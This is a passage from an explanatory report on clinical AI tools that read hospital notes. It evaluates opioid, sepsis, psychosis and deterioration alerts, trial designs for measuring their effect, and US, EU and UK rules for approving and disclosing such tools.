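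Neither standard makes a pipeline fully portable. Stanford used FHIR where it could, but also relied on Epic's own interfaces for tasks such as putting scores in a patient list. Its alerts used an older Epic method instead of CDS Hooks. Corbin and colleagues say that a hospital with a different record system would need extra software to use their design. The hospital still needs a security review because patient data leave the record. A program that uses FHIR to request notes by a local type name will also get nothing back after somebody changes that name.

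## Have text-based models improved care once switched on?

There is little good evidence so far that models reading clinical notes have made patients healthier. The best trial result is for CONCERN, a hospital warning system that relies mostly on when and how often nurses record things, not on what they write. Most tools are never tested in such a trial. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies that evaluated an AI tool for emergency departments. Eight tested the tool live or prospectively, and two assessed it after it was in use.

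### SMART-AI at Wisconsin

The Wisconsin study compared the first eight months of the opioid alert, March to October 2023, with the same months of 2021 and 2022. The three periods covered 51,760 adult hospital stays, about a third of them after the launch. The main outcome was the share of stays with an addiction consultation.

| Outcome | Before | After | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
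|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction consultation, all stays | 1.35% | 1.51% | 1.09 (0.93–1.28) |
| Medication for opioid use disorder, all stays | 0.76% | 0.71% | 0.87 (0.69–1.09) |
| Readmission within 30 days, all patients | 13.9% | 14.0% | 1.00 (0.94–1.07) |
| Readmission within 30 days, consulted patients | 13.7% | 7.9% | 0.53 (0.30–0.91) |
| Any return to hospital or emergency department within 30 days, consulted patients | 37.2% | 28.1% | 0.67 (0.47–0.94) |

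The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An odds ratio below 1 means the event was less likely after the launch. The study's headline result, "47% lower odds" of readmission, comes from an odds ratio of 0.53.

Afshar and colleagues conclude that the new workflow was non-inferior to the old one, meaning that consultations did not fall by more than a margin set in advance. This test was easy to pass, because doctors could still call the addiction team whenever they saw fit and adding an alert was unlikely to reduce consultations. The margin was also generous. The team chose half a percentage point expecting a starting rate of 3%, but the actual rate was 1.35%, so a fall of more than a third would have been acceptable. The result does not show that the alert could replace doctors' own referrals, because doctors kept making them.

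In 34 of the 157 stays with an alert, a clinician used it to order a consultation. Clinicians dismissed most of the 4,328 alerts without giving a reason. Most of the reasons they did give had nothing to do with the model's accuracy, as Afshar and colleagues point out, but the most common one, in 102 of 355 cases, was that the alert was inappropriate.

The addiction team completed 267 consultations for opioid patients after the launch, far more than the number of stays with an alert. At least 110 of these patients saw the team without any alert. The model may have scored them too low, or the alert may not have fired because somebody had already called the team. Which explanation is right matters for judging the model, and a hospital could find out by looking up the stored scores.

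The trial protocol, in *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder*, lists a better primary endpoint than the published comparison uses: the share of patients who screened positive, "or would have screened positive", and received a consultation. To measure this, the team would run the model on the notes from 2021 and 2022 and find the patients it would have flagged. If 30% of those patients had a consultation and 45% of patients flagged after the launch had one, the alert would look useful. The published comparison instead divides consultations by all hospital stays, and more than 98% of those patients had no consultation in either period. The protocol is inconsistent, however, because another passage says the team will report the outcome as a percentage of all admissions.

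### Did the alert reduce readmissions?

The UW School of Medicine and Public Health news page *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* says that patients the AI identified had 47% lower odds of readmission than patients whom staff referred on their own initiative. The study instead compared everyone who had a consultation after the launch with everyone who had one before it, and 233 of the 267 later consultations did not come through the alert.

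The alert's own referrals can explain less than a third of the fall in readmissions. At the earlier rate of 13.7%, about 37 of the 267 patients would have been readmitted, but only 21 were, a difference of about 16. Fewer than five of the 34 patients referred through the alert would have been readmitted at the old rate. Even if none of them were, at least 11 of the 16 avoided readmissions must have been among patients whom doctors referred in the usual way.

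Afshar and colleagues make a reasonable case that the alert nevertheless helped. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, insurance and other illnesses, and also appeared when they counted emergency visits and observation stays. They know of no major change at the hospital that would explain it. The repeated alerts may also have reminded doctors of what the addiction team offers. Earlier studies found that addiction consultations and medication started in hospital improve patients' health.

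The share of stays with a consultation rose from 1.35% to 1.51%, or about 28 extra stays, and the adjusted result is compatible with no increase. A doctor might have dismissed the alert on Monday and ordered a consultation from the usual menu on Tuesday, but if such reminders had led to some of the other 233 consultations, the rise should have been clear. It is also unclear why a reminder would improve the outcome for a patient whom the doctor was going to refer anyway.

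A change in who received consultations could explain the result, even if no patient benefited. Suppose 100 patients have a consultation and 14 of them are readmitted. The next year, the team sees 100 similar patients, of whom 14 are readmitted, and 50 milder cases, of whom 2 are readmitted. The readmission rate drops from 14% to 11%, although nobody's health has improved.

The mix of patients who received consults in Wisconsin changed. The share with alcohol misuse fell from 32% to 23%, and the share with liver disease from 11% to 5%. The share who received medication for opioid use disorder also fell, from 57% to 47%, so the lower readmission rate is hard to attribute to medication. The statistical adjustment included a general score for other illnesses, but not the severity of opioid use or whether patients had housing.

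Events outside the hospital may also have contributed to the fall in readmissions. In December 2022, two months before the comparison period began, Congress abolished the waiver that US doctors had needed to prescribe buprenorphine, a main treatment for opioid use disorder. This could have made it easier for patients to continue treatment after discharge. The earlier periods also fell during the Covid-19 pandemic. Because the regression treats 2021 and 2022 as a single block, it cannot show whether readmissions were already falling before the alert.

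The result could also be partly luck. With 24 readmissions instead of 21, the unadjusted difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

The unchanged readmission rate among all patients is inconclusive, because sixteen fewer readmissions would lower the hospital's total by only about 1%, far too little for this study to detect. But the unchanged rate does make it less likely that a general improvement at the hospital explains the fall among consulted patients.

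*Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* rightly treats the finding as an association, because the study did not fully control for trends over time. The result justifies a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence that the alert prevented hospital admissions.

The financial case depends on the same 16 readmissions. Afshar and colleagues divide eight months of running costs, excluding the cost of building the system, by the number of readmissions avoided and get $6,801 for each (95% confidence interval $3,915 to $50,524). A readmission costs $16,300 on average. If the alert prevented only the readmissions that its own referrals could account for, preventing each one cost more than $22,000. The university also reports savings of $108,800, but this seems to be a cost mistakenly reported as savings, since it equals 16 readmissions multiplied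 by the $6,800 spent to avoid each one.

### COMPOSER-LLM: reading notes only in doubtful cases

UC San Diego Health uses a language model to reduce false sepsis alerts in two emergency departments. The underlying model, COMPOSER, calculates a sepsis score every hour from coded data such as laboratory results and vital signs. It labels patients who are too unlike its training data as "indeterminate" instead of scoring them, as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, explain. COMPOSER-LLM adds the notes, but only for scores near the alert threshold:

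- At a score of 0.75 or more, the nurse gets an alert and the language model plays no part.
- Below 0.5, nothing happens.
- Between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model reads the patient's notes before the system decides whether to alert.

For each sign on a list, such as fever or confusion, the software finds the relevant passages in all the notes written since the patient arrived. The language model marks the sign as present or absent, with a short justification. A separate calculator then uses these results to rank sepsis against other conditions that resemble it. The nurse gets an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the language model has also found a suspected bacterial infection.

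The calculator relies on Bayes' rule:

P(D | S) = P(D) × P(S | D) ÷ P(S)

The system ranks a diagnosis higher if the signs in the patient's notes are common in people who have it. This requires a figure for how often each sign occurs in each disease, and some of the figures look odd. *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, by Shashikumar and Nemati, describes an earlier version of the system that used 0.9 for fever in sepsis but only 0.05 for low blood pressure and for a fast heart rate, both of which are common in sepsis. The low values might be deliberate, since COMPOSER already uses vital signs, but a hospital that copies the design should check them.

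Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, tested COMPOSER-LLM on past records and then on live ones. On past records, it had a sensitivity of 72.1% and a positive predictive value of 52.9%, compared with 72.9% and 22.6% for COMPOSER alone. The live results, from 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024, were slightly better:

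| System | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per day in a 20-bed unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 16 |
| With notes, checking only for signs of sepsis | 70.5% | 36.3% | 10 |
| With notes, comparing sepsis with other diagnoses | 70.8% | 58.2% | 4 |

Most of the improvement came from considering what else could be wrong with the patient. The notes were much less useful alone. Without COMPOSER's score, the language model identified sepsis from the notes in past records with a sensitivity of 34.4% and a positive predictive value of 35.1%.

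The language model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that the hospital could run in its own secure cloud, so patients' notes did not have to go to an outside company. Shashikumar and Nemati found that a much smaller model, Llama-3 8B, did about as well in the simpler version of the system and cost $1.21 an hour to run instead of $5.67, though both models are now old.

The reported sensitivity is probably too high. Shashikumar and Nemati, describing what appear to be the same 754 visits, say they included only patients whose COMPOSER score had gone above 0.5 at least once. A patient with sepsis whose score stayed below 0.5 would get no alert but would not count as a missed case. Excluding such patients does not affect the positive predictive value, because they never trigger an alert.

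#### Were the false alarms really false?

Two clinicians on the research team reviewed the charts of 50 patients who had triggered an alert but did not meet the definition of sepsis. Both agreed that 31 of them (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues argue that most of these patients would have benefited from the alert, since early antibiotics might have prevented sepsis.

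This is too optimistic. The reviewers looked for suspected infections, not confirmed ones, although according to the paper's abstract 62% of the patients "had bacterial infections". The finding is also partly built into the system, because in the doubtful range it alerts only if the language model finds a suspicion of infection in the notes. If a doctor had already written "possible pneumonia, start antibiotics", the alert gave the team no new information. An alert would be more useful when the language model infers an infection from findings that nobody has yet connected, such as a fever and a high white cell count, which it can also do. The review did not separate these cases.

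The same rule could suppress alerts for the patients who most need them. If a septic patient's score is 0.6 and the notes contain no sign of infection, COMPOSER alone would alert the nurse, since its threshold was 0.6, but COMPOSER-LLM would not. Overall sensitivity hardly changed, so the new system must have caught about as many additional septic patients as it newly missed, but the ones it missed may have been those whom doctors were also missing.

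#### What changed after the switch

The two emergency departments replaced COMPOSER with COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the 20 months before the switch with the eight months after it. The share of alerts that staff answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%.

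The researchers used the earlier period to forecast what the rate would have been if the model had not been switched on, taking into account the season, patients' other illnesses and the number of visits. The actual rate was 5 to 15% below the forecast. This makes a gradual trend a less likely explanation, but another change at about the same time, such as new staff training, could still explain the difference.

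The number of alerts nearly doubled, from about 127 a month to about 247, and the abstract does not explain why. If these counts are comparable, staff answered "no infection suspected" roughly 35 times a month before the switch and 50 times a month afterwards. They rejected a smaller share of the alerts, but probably more in total.

The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract's title says the new system did not delay antibiotics. That is plausible, but a non-significant difference does not prove it. The times varied widely, and the median could hide delays for the few patients whose alerts the new rule suppressed. The abstract reports nothing about deaths or length of stay. Shashikumar and Nemati call for studies such as randomised trials to measure the effect on patients.

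### The London psychosis alert

Staff responded much more often to an alert in south London, where researchers contacted them personally. In *Real-world implementation of precision psychiatry*, Oliver, Spada and colleagues (2021) tested a calculator that uses age, gender, ethnicity and diagnosis to estimate a mental health patient's risk of developing psychosis. It does not read clinical notes, although the researchers suggest adding information from them later.

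Over almost a year, the software screened 3,722 patients, and the researchers sent 115 alerts to the clinicians responsible for those at highest risk. Of these, 89 (77%) got a reply. 33 clinicians answered the first email, and 30 replied only after a phone call. Putting the patient's name in the email instead of an identification number raised the response rate from 38% to 59%. A hospital that wants clinicians to respond to rare alerts should consider paying somebody to follow them up, which is feasible for two alerts a week but not for thousands.

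A reply did not always lead to an assessment. After exclusions, clinicians referred 39 of 71 patients, and the most common reason for not referring was that the patient was too ill to take part. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the alert prevented psychosis or led to earlier treatment. The calculator had flagged only nine of the 38 screened patients who developed a psychotic disorder within six months. Oliver and colleagues say they chose the threshold only to test whether the process was workable, and do not recommend it for clinical use.

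### How can a trial isolate the effect of an alert?

A before-and-after study can isolate a tool's effect only if patients' outcomes would have stayed the same without it. But staff, patients, treatments and laws all change over time, and a hospital often buys a tool when it is already trying to improve. Hospitals also tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Adjusting for age and illness helps only with recorded differences. Most of the earlier research on electronic warning scores used this design, and Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that simultaneous events may strongly distort such studies.

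To measure an alert's effect, hospitals can compare patients with and without it during the same months. Vanderbilt did this for its suicide alert by randomising individual visits. Randomising visits is simple, but a doctor who sees an opioid alert for one patient may start asking the next patient about opioids too, even if that patient is in the group without alerts. This shrinks the difference between the groups and makes the alert look less effective than it is.

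A cluster-randomised trial reduces this problem by randomising whole wards. The model runs on every ward, but staff see its alerts on only half of them. Researchers then compare all flagged patients on the two sets of wards, whether or not they had a consultation. This also removes the main weakness of the Wisconsin readmission result, because the alert cannot change who is in the comparison. Some spillover remains because doctors and patients move between wards. Researchers usually handle patient transfers by counting each patient under their first ward.

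A stepped-wedge trial suits a hospital that intends to give every ward the alert eventually. All wards start without it and switch it on in a random order:

| Ward | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | On | On | On |
| B | Off | Off | On | On |
| C | Off | Off | Off | On |

Suppose readmissions among flagged patients on ward A fall from 14% to 10% when the alert goes live in month 3. In a before-and-after study, the alert would appear to have caused the whole four-point drop. But if readmissions fall from 14% to 11% in the same month on wards B and C, which don't have the alert yet, three of the four points have another cause. Because more wards have the alert in later months, a trial with this staggered rollout needs a statistical model to separate the alert's effect from changes over time. A real trial would also need many more than three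 wards.

#### How many patients would an opioid trial need?

If an alert cut readmissions among flagged patients from 13.7% to 7.9%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 450 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Wisconsin flagged 157 stays in eight months, so enrolling both groups there would take almost four years.

Randomising wards takes longer, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits and tend to have similar outcomes. The number of patients has to increase by a factor called the design effect:

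design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of flagged patients per ward, and ρ measures how similar patients on the same ward are, from 0 (no more alike than patients on different wards) to 1 (identical). With 50 flagged patients per ward and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is about 1.5, and the trial would take Wisconsin nearly six years. That estimate is optimistic, because an alert that clinicians usually dismiss will have a smaller effect. The trial would need to include several hospitals or measure something more common than readmission, such as whether flagged patients start treatment.

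### CONCERN: a trial across hospital wards

CONCERN's developers had enough wards and patients to run a cluster-randomised trial. The system warns doctors and nurses that a patient may be about to deteriorate. It builds on the observation that worried nurses check on a patient more often and write more, sometimes well before the vital signs change. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which describes the thinking behind the model, reports that colleagues rarely look at these entries.

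CONCERN mostly uses patterns in how nurses chart. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, list inputs such as how often nurses record vital signs, add comments to them, give medicines prescribed "as needed", withhold medicines and write notes. The model combines these inputs over the previous 12 hours. The team also tried the words in nursing notes as inputs, but the protocol does not report how much they contribute to the final score. CONCERN is therefore only indirect evidence about a model like SMART-AI, which depends entirely on the content of the notes.

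The output is a coloured icon in the patient list. The team set the cut-offs so that 2 to 3% of patients would be red (showing signs of deterioration) and 20 to 25% yellow (at increased risk). In earlier tests on past records, the model was about as accurate as a common warning score based on vital signs but detected deterioration 42 hours sooner.

In their protocol, Rossetti and colleagues planned a trial on 86 wards in four hospitals in New York and Massachusetts. They randomised wards instead of patients because clinicians move around the hospital. They also planned to end the trial by hiding the icons while the model kept running. If outcomes improve when the icons appear and worsen again when they disappear, coincidence is a much less likely explanation.

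A study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 covered 74 wards and about 60,900 hospital stays. On wards that displayed the model's icons, patients' risk of dying at any given point in their stay was about 36% lower, and stays were about a tenth shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, perhaps because staff recognised deterioration sooner.

This is far better evidence of benefit than the results from Wisconsin or San Diego. The fall in deaths is surprisingly large for a coloured icon, though, so a second trial in other hospitals would be valuable. The result also supports the idea that a model can help by repeating a clinician's suspicion to a colleague who can act on it. Researchers could test whether the words in the notes add anything by giving some wards a version that uses only charting patterns and others a version that also reads the text.

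## Who has to approve the tool, and what must they be shown?

A hospital's own committees usually decide whether to switch on an alert, and a federal regulator has authority only if the software counts as a medical device. No US law requires a trial like CONCERN's before the alert is switched on.

### Approval inside the hospital

Several groups can delay or stop a tool. A decision support committee controls what appears in the record system, and a security office decides whether patient data may leave it. In the US, an institutional review board (an ethics committee) must review research on patients, such as a randomised trial, but a hospital that introduces the same tool as "quality improvement" may not need the board's approval. The clinicians who will have to respond to the tool's alerts should also have a veto, or at least a say over the workload, as Wisconsin's addiction team did.

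Duke Health in North Carolina has published an account of how it coordinates these decisions. Since 2021, one oversight group has kept a register of the algorithms used in patient care, and by 2022 it was managing 52 models. A model goes through four phases: development, silent evaluation, evaluation of its effectiveness in use, and general deployment. It must pass a review before moving to the next phase, so the hospital can reject a weak model before anyone spends much money on it or comes to depend on it.

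For an opioid screener, reviewers could reasonably ask for the following:

| Decision | Evidence to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Start a silent trial | A temporal test with a fixed prediction time, and the action the alert will prompt | Leakage can inflate the accuracy |
| Start a pilot on a few wards | Sensitivity, calibration and alert rate on all live admissions, with results by patient group | Wisconsin's forecast of 26 flagged patients per 1,000 was almost three times the actual rate |
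| Launch across the hospital | Dismissals, actions taken and errors that clinicians found | Six favourable survey answers gave no warning that clinicians would dismiss nine in ten alerts |
| Keep the tool | A comparison with similar patients who had no alert | Wisconsin's consultation rate barely changed |

Each tool needs a clinical owner, who is responsible for what happens after an alert, and a technical owner, who is responsible for the software. For the opioid screener, the clinical owner should probably be the head of the addiction service, not the researcher who built the model. Researchers leave when a grant ends, and the alert may keep firing afterward.

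The committee should also decide in advance who may stop the tool. Staff on call for the record system should be able to hide an alert at any hour without waiting for a meeting. Switching it back on should require the clinical owner's agreement, since somebody has to find out what went wrong. If nurses rely on a sepsis alert, the hospital also needs a fallback, such as a manual checklist, while the alert is hidden.

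#### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It asks hospitals to have:

- a governance structure and written policies
- privacy protection and openness with patients
- data security
- continuing checks on quality
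- confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- training for staff

The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum sensitivity or maximum number of false alarms. The two organisations also announced plans for a voluntary certification based on it. Certification could show that a hospital has a sensible process, but it would be weak evidence that any particular model works there.

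### When does decision support count as a medical device in the US?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016 Congress exempted decision support that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets them:

1. **Inputs.** The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or monitoring devices, or patterns of repeated measurements.
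2. **Medical information.** It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendations.** It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. **Independent review.** It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

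Software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt. The guidance is not legally binding, so a developer can argue for another reading of the law.

Clinical notes fit the first two criteria fairly well. FDA counts discharge summaries and written radiology reports as medical information, although software that analyses the scan itself is a device. But well-understood and accepted sources must support the information's relevance to patient care. An old heroin overdose is clearly relevant to opioid risk. The number of words in a patient's notes, which ranked among the most important features in some of the Dutch violence models, is much harder to defend. The guidance does not address inputs of that kind.

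#### Risk scores

Software that gives one specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the recommendations criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device, and the agency could change this policy.

In one of FDA's examples, the policy covers a program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also covers a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate action.

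This loosens the rules for risk models. Under FDA's 2022 guidance, a risk score for a specific disease was a reason to deny the exemption.

#### Urgent decisions

Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in their slides for an FDA event, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that FDA no longer considers urgency under the recommendations criterion but still considers it for independent review. The policy of not enforcing the rules applies only to software that meets the other criteria, so it cannot cover an urgent alert.

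FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared. The agency argues that the bias gets worse when clinicians have no time to consider other information.

The guidance sets no cutoff in hours between urgent and non-urgent decisions. A US version of PRIME, the Canadian model that predicts self-harm, violence and other events in the next 24 hours, would probably support decisions too urgent for the exemption. NYUTron's 30-day readmission score is harder to classify. A doctor has time to reread the discharge note, but FDA's list of devices includes software that predicts heart failure hospitalisation from daily measurements, partly because that software supports urgent decisions.

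#### A basis that clinicians can review

For software to meet the independent review criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and report the results of validation studies. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or corrupted data. For a text-based model, that would mean telling the clinician when the emergency department's notes have not arrived.

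The most useful example for text-based models is software that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. It was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision is not urgent. FDA nevertheless classes it as a device, because the doctor cannot see:

- which information from the record or report the software considered
- details of the development and validation data, such as the spread of cases across sites and ethnic groups
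- which variables most influenced the recommendation

Large training data and a good summary result are therefore not enough.

#### The opioid screener and the sepsis alert

Here is how the criteria probably apply to a screener like SMART-AI and a sepsis alert like COMPOSER-LLM:

| Criterion | Opioid screener | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Meets it | Probably fails if it analyses hourly vital signs |
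| Medical information | Probably meets it | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Recommendations | Uncertain | Fails |
| Independent review | Uncertain, and depends on what the alert shows | Fails |
| Likely result | Could go either way | Device |

The sepsis alert is easy to classify because FDA's list of devices includes software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a health professional. Adding a language model that reads the notes does not change the classification. A better explanation would not change the classification either, since the nurse would still have little time to check it.

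The first difficulty with the opioid screener is that it recommends only referral to an addiction team. For the man with the infected arm, a ward doctor could also reasonably start with a few questions or review his pain treatment. If several responses are appropriate, an alert that recommends only one seems to fail the criterion. It also seems to fall outside FDA's non-enforcement policy, although the policy covers similar-looking software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, such as referral to a surgical spine specialist. Listing the options would probably solve this, because FDA accepts lists of next steps.

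Independent review is a bigger problem. Clinicians have enough time for it, since most patients stay for days, but the published account of SMART-AI does not describe the alert as showing which concepts raised the score. If the alert shows only a high risk and a recommendation, it has much the same defect as the mammography software. Showing the sentences behind the score, with their authors and dates, would strengthen the case for exemption. They would have to be the sentences that influenced the score, because FDA wants clinicians to understand how the software's logic applied to the patient.

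#### What if the tool is a device?

A device generally needs FDA authorisation before sale, unless its type is exempt. The most common route is a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer argues that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A hospital buying a sepsis alert should ask for proof of authorisation, or for the vendor's written reasons for not having it.

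FDA authorisation is not good evidence that a tool helps patients. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Regulatory Review by company founder Michael Craige, reports that FDA cleared 295 AI devices in 2025, and fewer than 2% had support from randomised trials. Craige also cites an analysis in which most public 510(k) summaries lacked details on study design, sample size and patient demographics. A committee therefore needs the same evidence for an authorised tool as for one FDA has not reviewed.

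The rules are less clear for software that a hospital builds for its own patients. The four criteria concern what the software does, not who made it, but Craige lists internally developed models among the tools that often fall outside FDA's jurisdiction. A hospital that builds its own sepsis alert should get legal advice instead of assuming the alert is exempt.

### The disclosure rule that ends in December 2026

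Under another federal rule, hospitals have for nearly two years received information about predictive tools, including many that FDA does not review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

A rule called HTI-1 required developers of certified software to disclose 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each predictive tool they supplied. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the deadline as 31 December 2024. Users had to be able to read the information in plain language, either on the screen or through a link. It covered:

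- who developed and paid for the tool
- its intended use, and uses to avoid
- the training data
- steps taken to make it fair
- external validation and measures of performance
- plans for maintenance and updates

Developers also had to manage their tools' risks, including those to safety, fairness and privacy. These duties applied to a sepsis model supplied by Epic, but not in the same way to a screener a hospital had built itself.

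A new rule, HTI-5, removes both the disclosure and the risk management requirements. ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress, gives the main effective date as 28 December 2026. The old requirements apply until then, so hospitals have a few weeks to save copies of the disclosures for tools they use.

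#### Why the government removed it

The government set out its case in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). Health record developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the disclosed information. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of it. ONC had once estimated that the disclosures could save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to better sepsis models, but it found no evidence of this benefit. It also accepted the developers' complaint that other technology companies selling similar tools did not face the same requirements, and argued that the burden held back innovation.

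According to the blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), the final rule gives similar reasons and adds that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others.

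The evidence that the disclosures failed is weak. Hospitals had used them for less than a year when ONC proposed the change, which left very little time to study their effect on care. The lack of public evidence that anyone opened them would also be expected if nobody was tracking their use. But the government is probably right that few clinicians would read 31 facts about an alert while treating a patient.

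#### What the critics say

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the disclosure requirement, and that some named hospital governance, procurement and safety teams as the main audience for the disclosures. These teams could use the information to compare products and later check whether a tool performed as promised. The Regulatory Review similarly objects that removing the requirement shifts the work to buyers, who will each have to devise their own questions for every algorithm.

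In an inquiry into hospital algorithms that began in 2022, the California Department of Justice (2026) found that many of the hospitals it asked relied on vendors' own assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors had built their models. The department also cites a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of respondents rated transparency as important.

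These findings show that hospitals want information, but not that the federal disclosures gave them what they needed. The inquiry began more than two years before the requirement took effect. The survey covered the coalition's own members, who probably care more about transparency than most, and people who rate information as important may not use it. California's suggestion that ONC improve the disclosures instead of abolishing them seems reasonable, since neither side has good evidence about how hospitals used them.

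Nonalgorithmic argues that for tools outside FDA's review, the federal minimum is now the discrimination rule alone. This is nearly right, but a vendor that claims FDA's exemption still has a reason to disclose much of the same information. FDA recommends that exempt software come with a description of its intended use, inputs, training data and validation results. A hospital can ask for this description and treat a refusal as a warning about both the vendor's legal position and its product. This safeguard is limited because FDA doesn't check exempt tools before they go on sale.

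#### What to put in the contract

Hospitals can keep most of the benefit by writing the 31 facts into their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and requiring an updated set with every new version of the model. The contract should also give the hospital the raw scores and the right to run a silent trial. A large hospital system can probably get these terms. A small hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people to read the answers, so it stands to lose the most from the change.

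Disclosures cannot replace local testing. A hospital that had carefully read Epic's fact sheet on its first sepsis model would still have overestimated the model's performance.

ONC's HTI-5 proposal would narrow the range of data that certified software must make available to predictive tools, but it would keep clinical notes on the list, which is useful for text-based tools.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

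The European Union has no direct equivalent of the US exemption for decision support. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or higher. A sepsis alert would probably be in class IIb or III. An opioid screener is harder to classify, because a missed case could end in an overdose but the alert only suggests a consultation.

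A hospital can avoid the notified body if it builds a device and uses it only on its own patients. It must run a suitable quality system, meet the general safety requirements and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity. If Utrecht's violence model counted as a medical device, the hospital could perhaps have used this route for its own wards, but it could not have transferred the model to the hospital near Rotterdam.

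The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device and must be assessed by a notified body, and systems for triaging emergency patients. Manufacturers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs, and assign trained staff to oversee it.

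The dates for these duties have been in flux:

| System | Date in the 2024 Act | Latest date in the Commission's 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices that need a notified body | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The difference matters most for a tool like CARES, the planned suicide-risk alert for Catalan emergency departments. If CARES counts as a triage system, the original timetable would already apply to it in December 2026, so developers should check the amended Act before relying on the later date. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed simpler rules for medical devices, which would exempt the devices from many of the AI Act's direct requirements.

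In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The National Health Service in England also has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Under each, a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees a log of possible hazards and a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable. The hospital must therefore consider risks in its own workflow, such as an alert that reaches the wrong team, even if the manufacturer has met DCB0129.

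### What should a published study report?

Committees in any country depend heavily on published studies, which often omit what they most need to know. Researchers have drawn up checklists for the different stages of testing:

| Checklist | Stage | Examples of what authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development, retrospective tests and external validation | Source of the patients, definition of the outcome, missing data, sample size, calibration, fairness |
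| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use by clinicians on live patients | Who used the tool, how it fitted into their work, whether they followed it, errors and harms, changes during the study |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | Version of the model, handling of missing or poor inputs, how the output affected decisions, analysis of errors |

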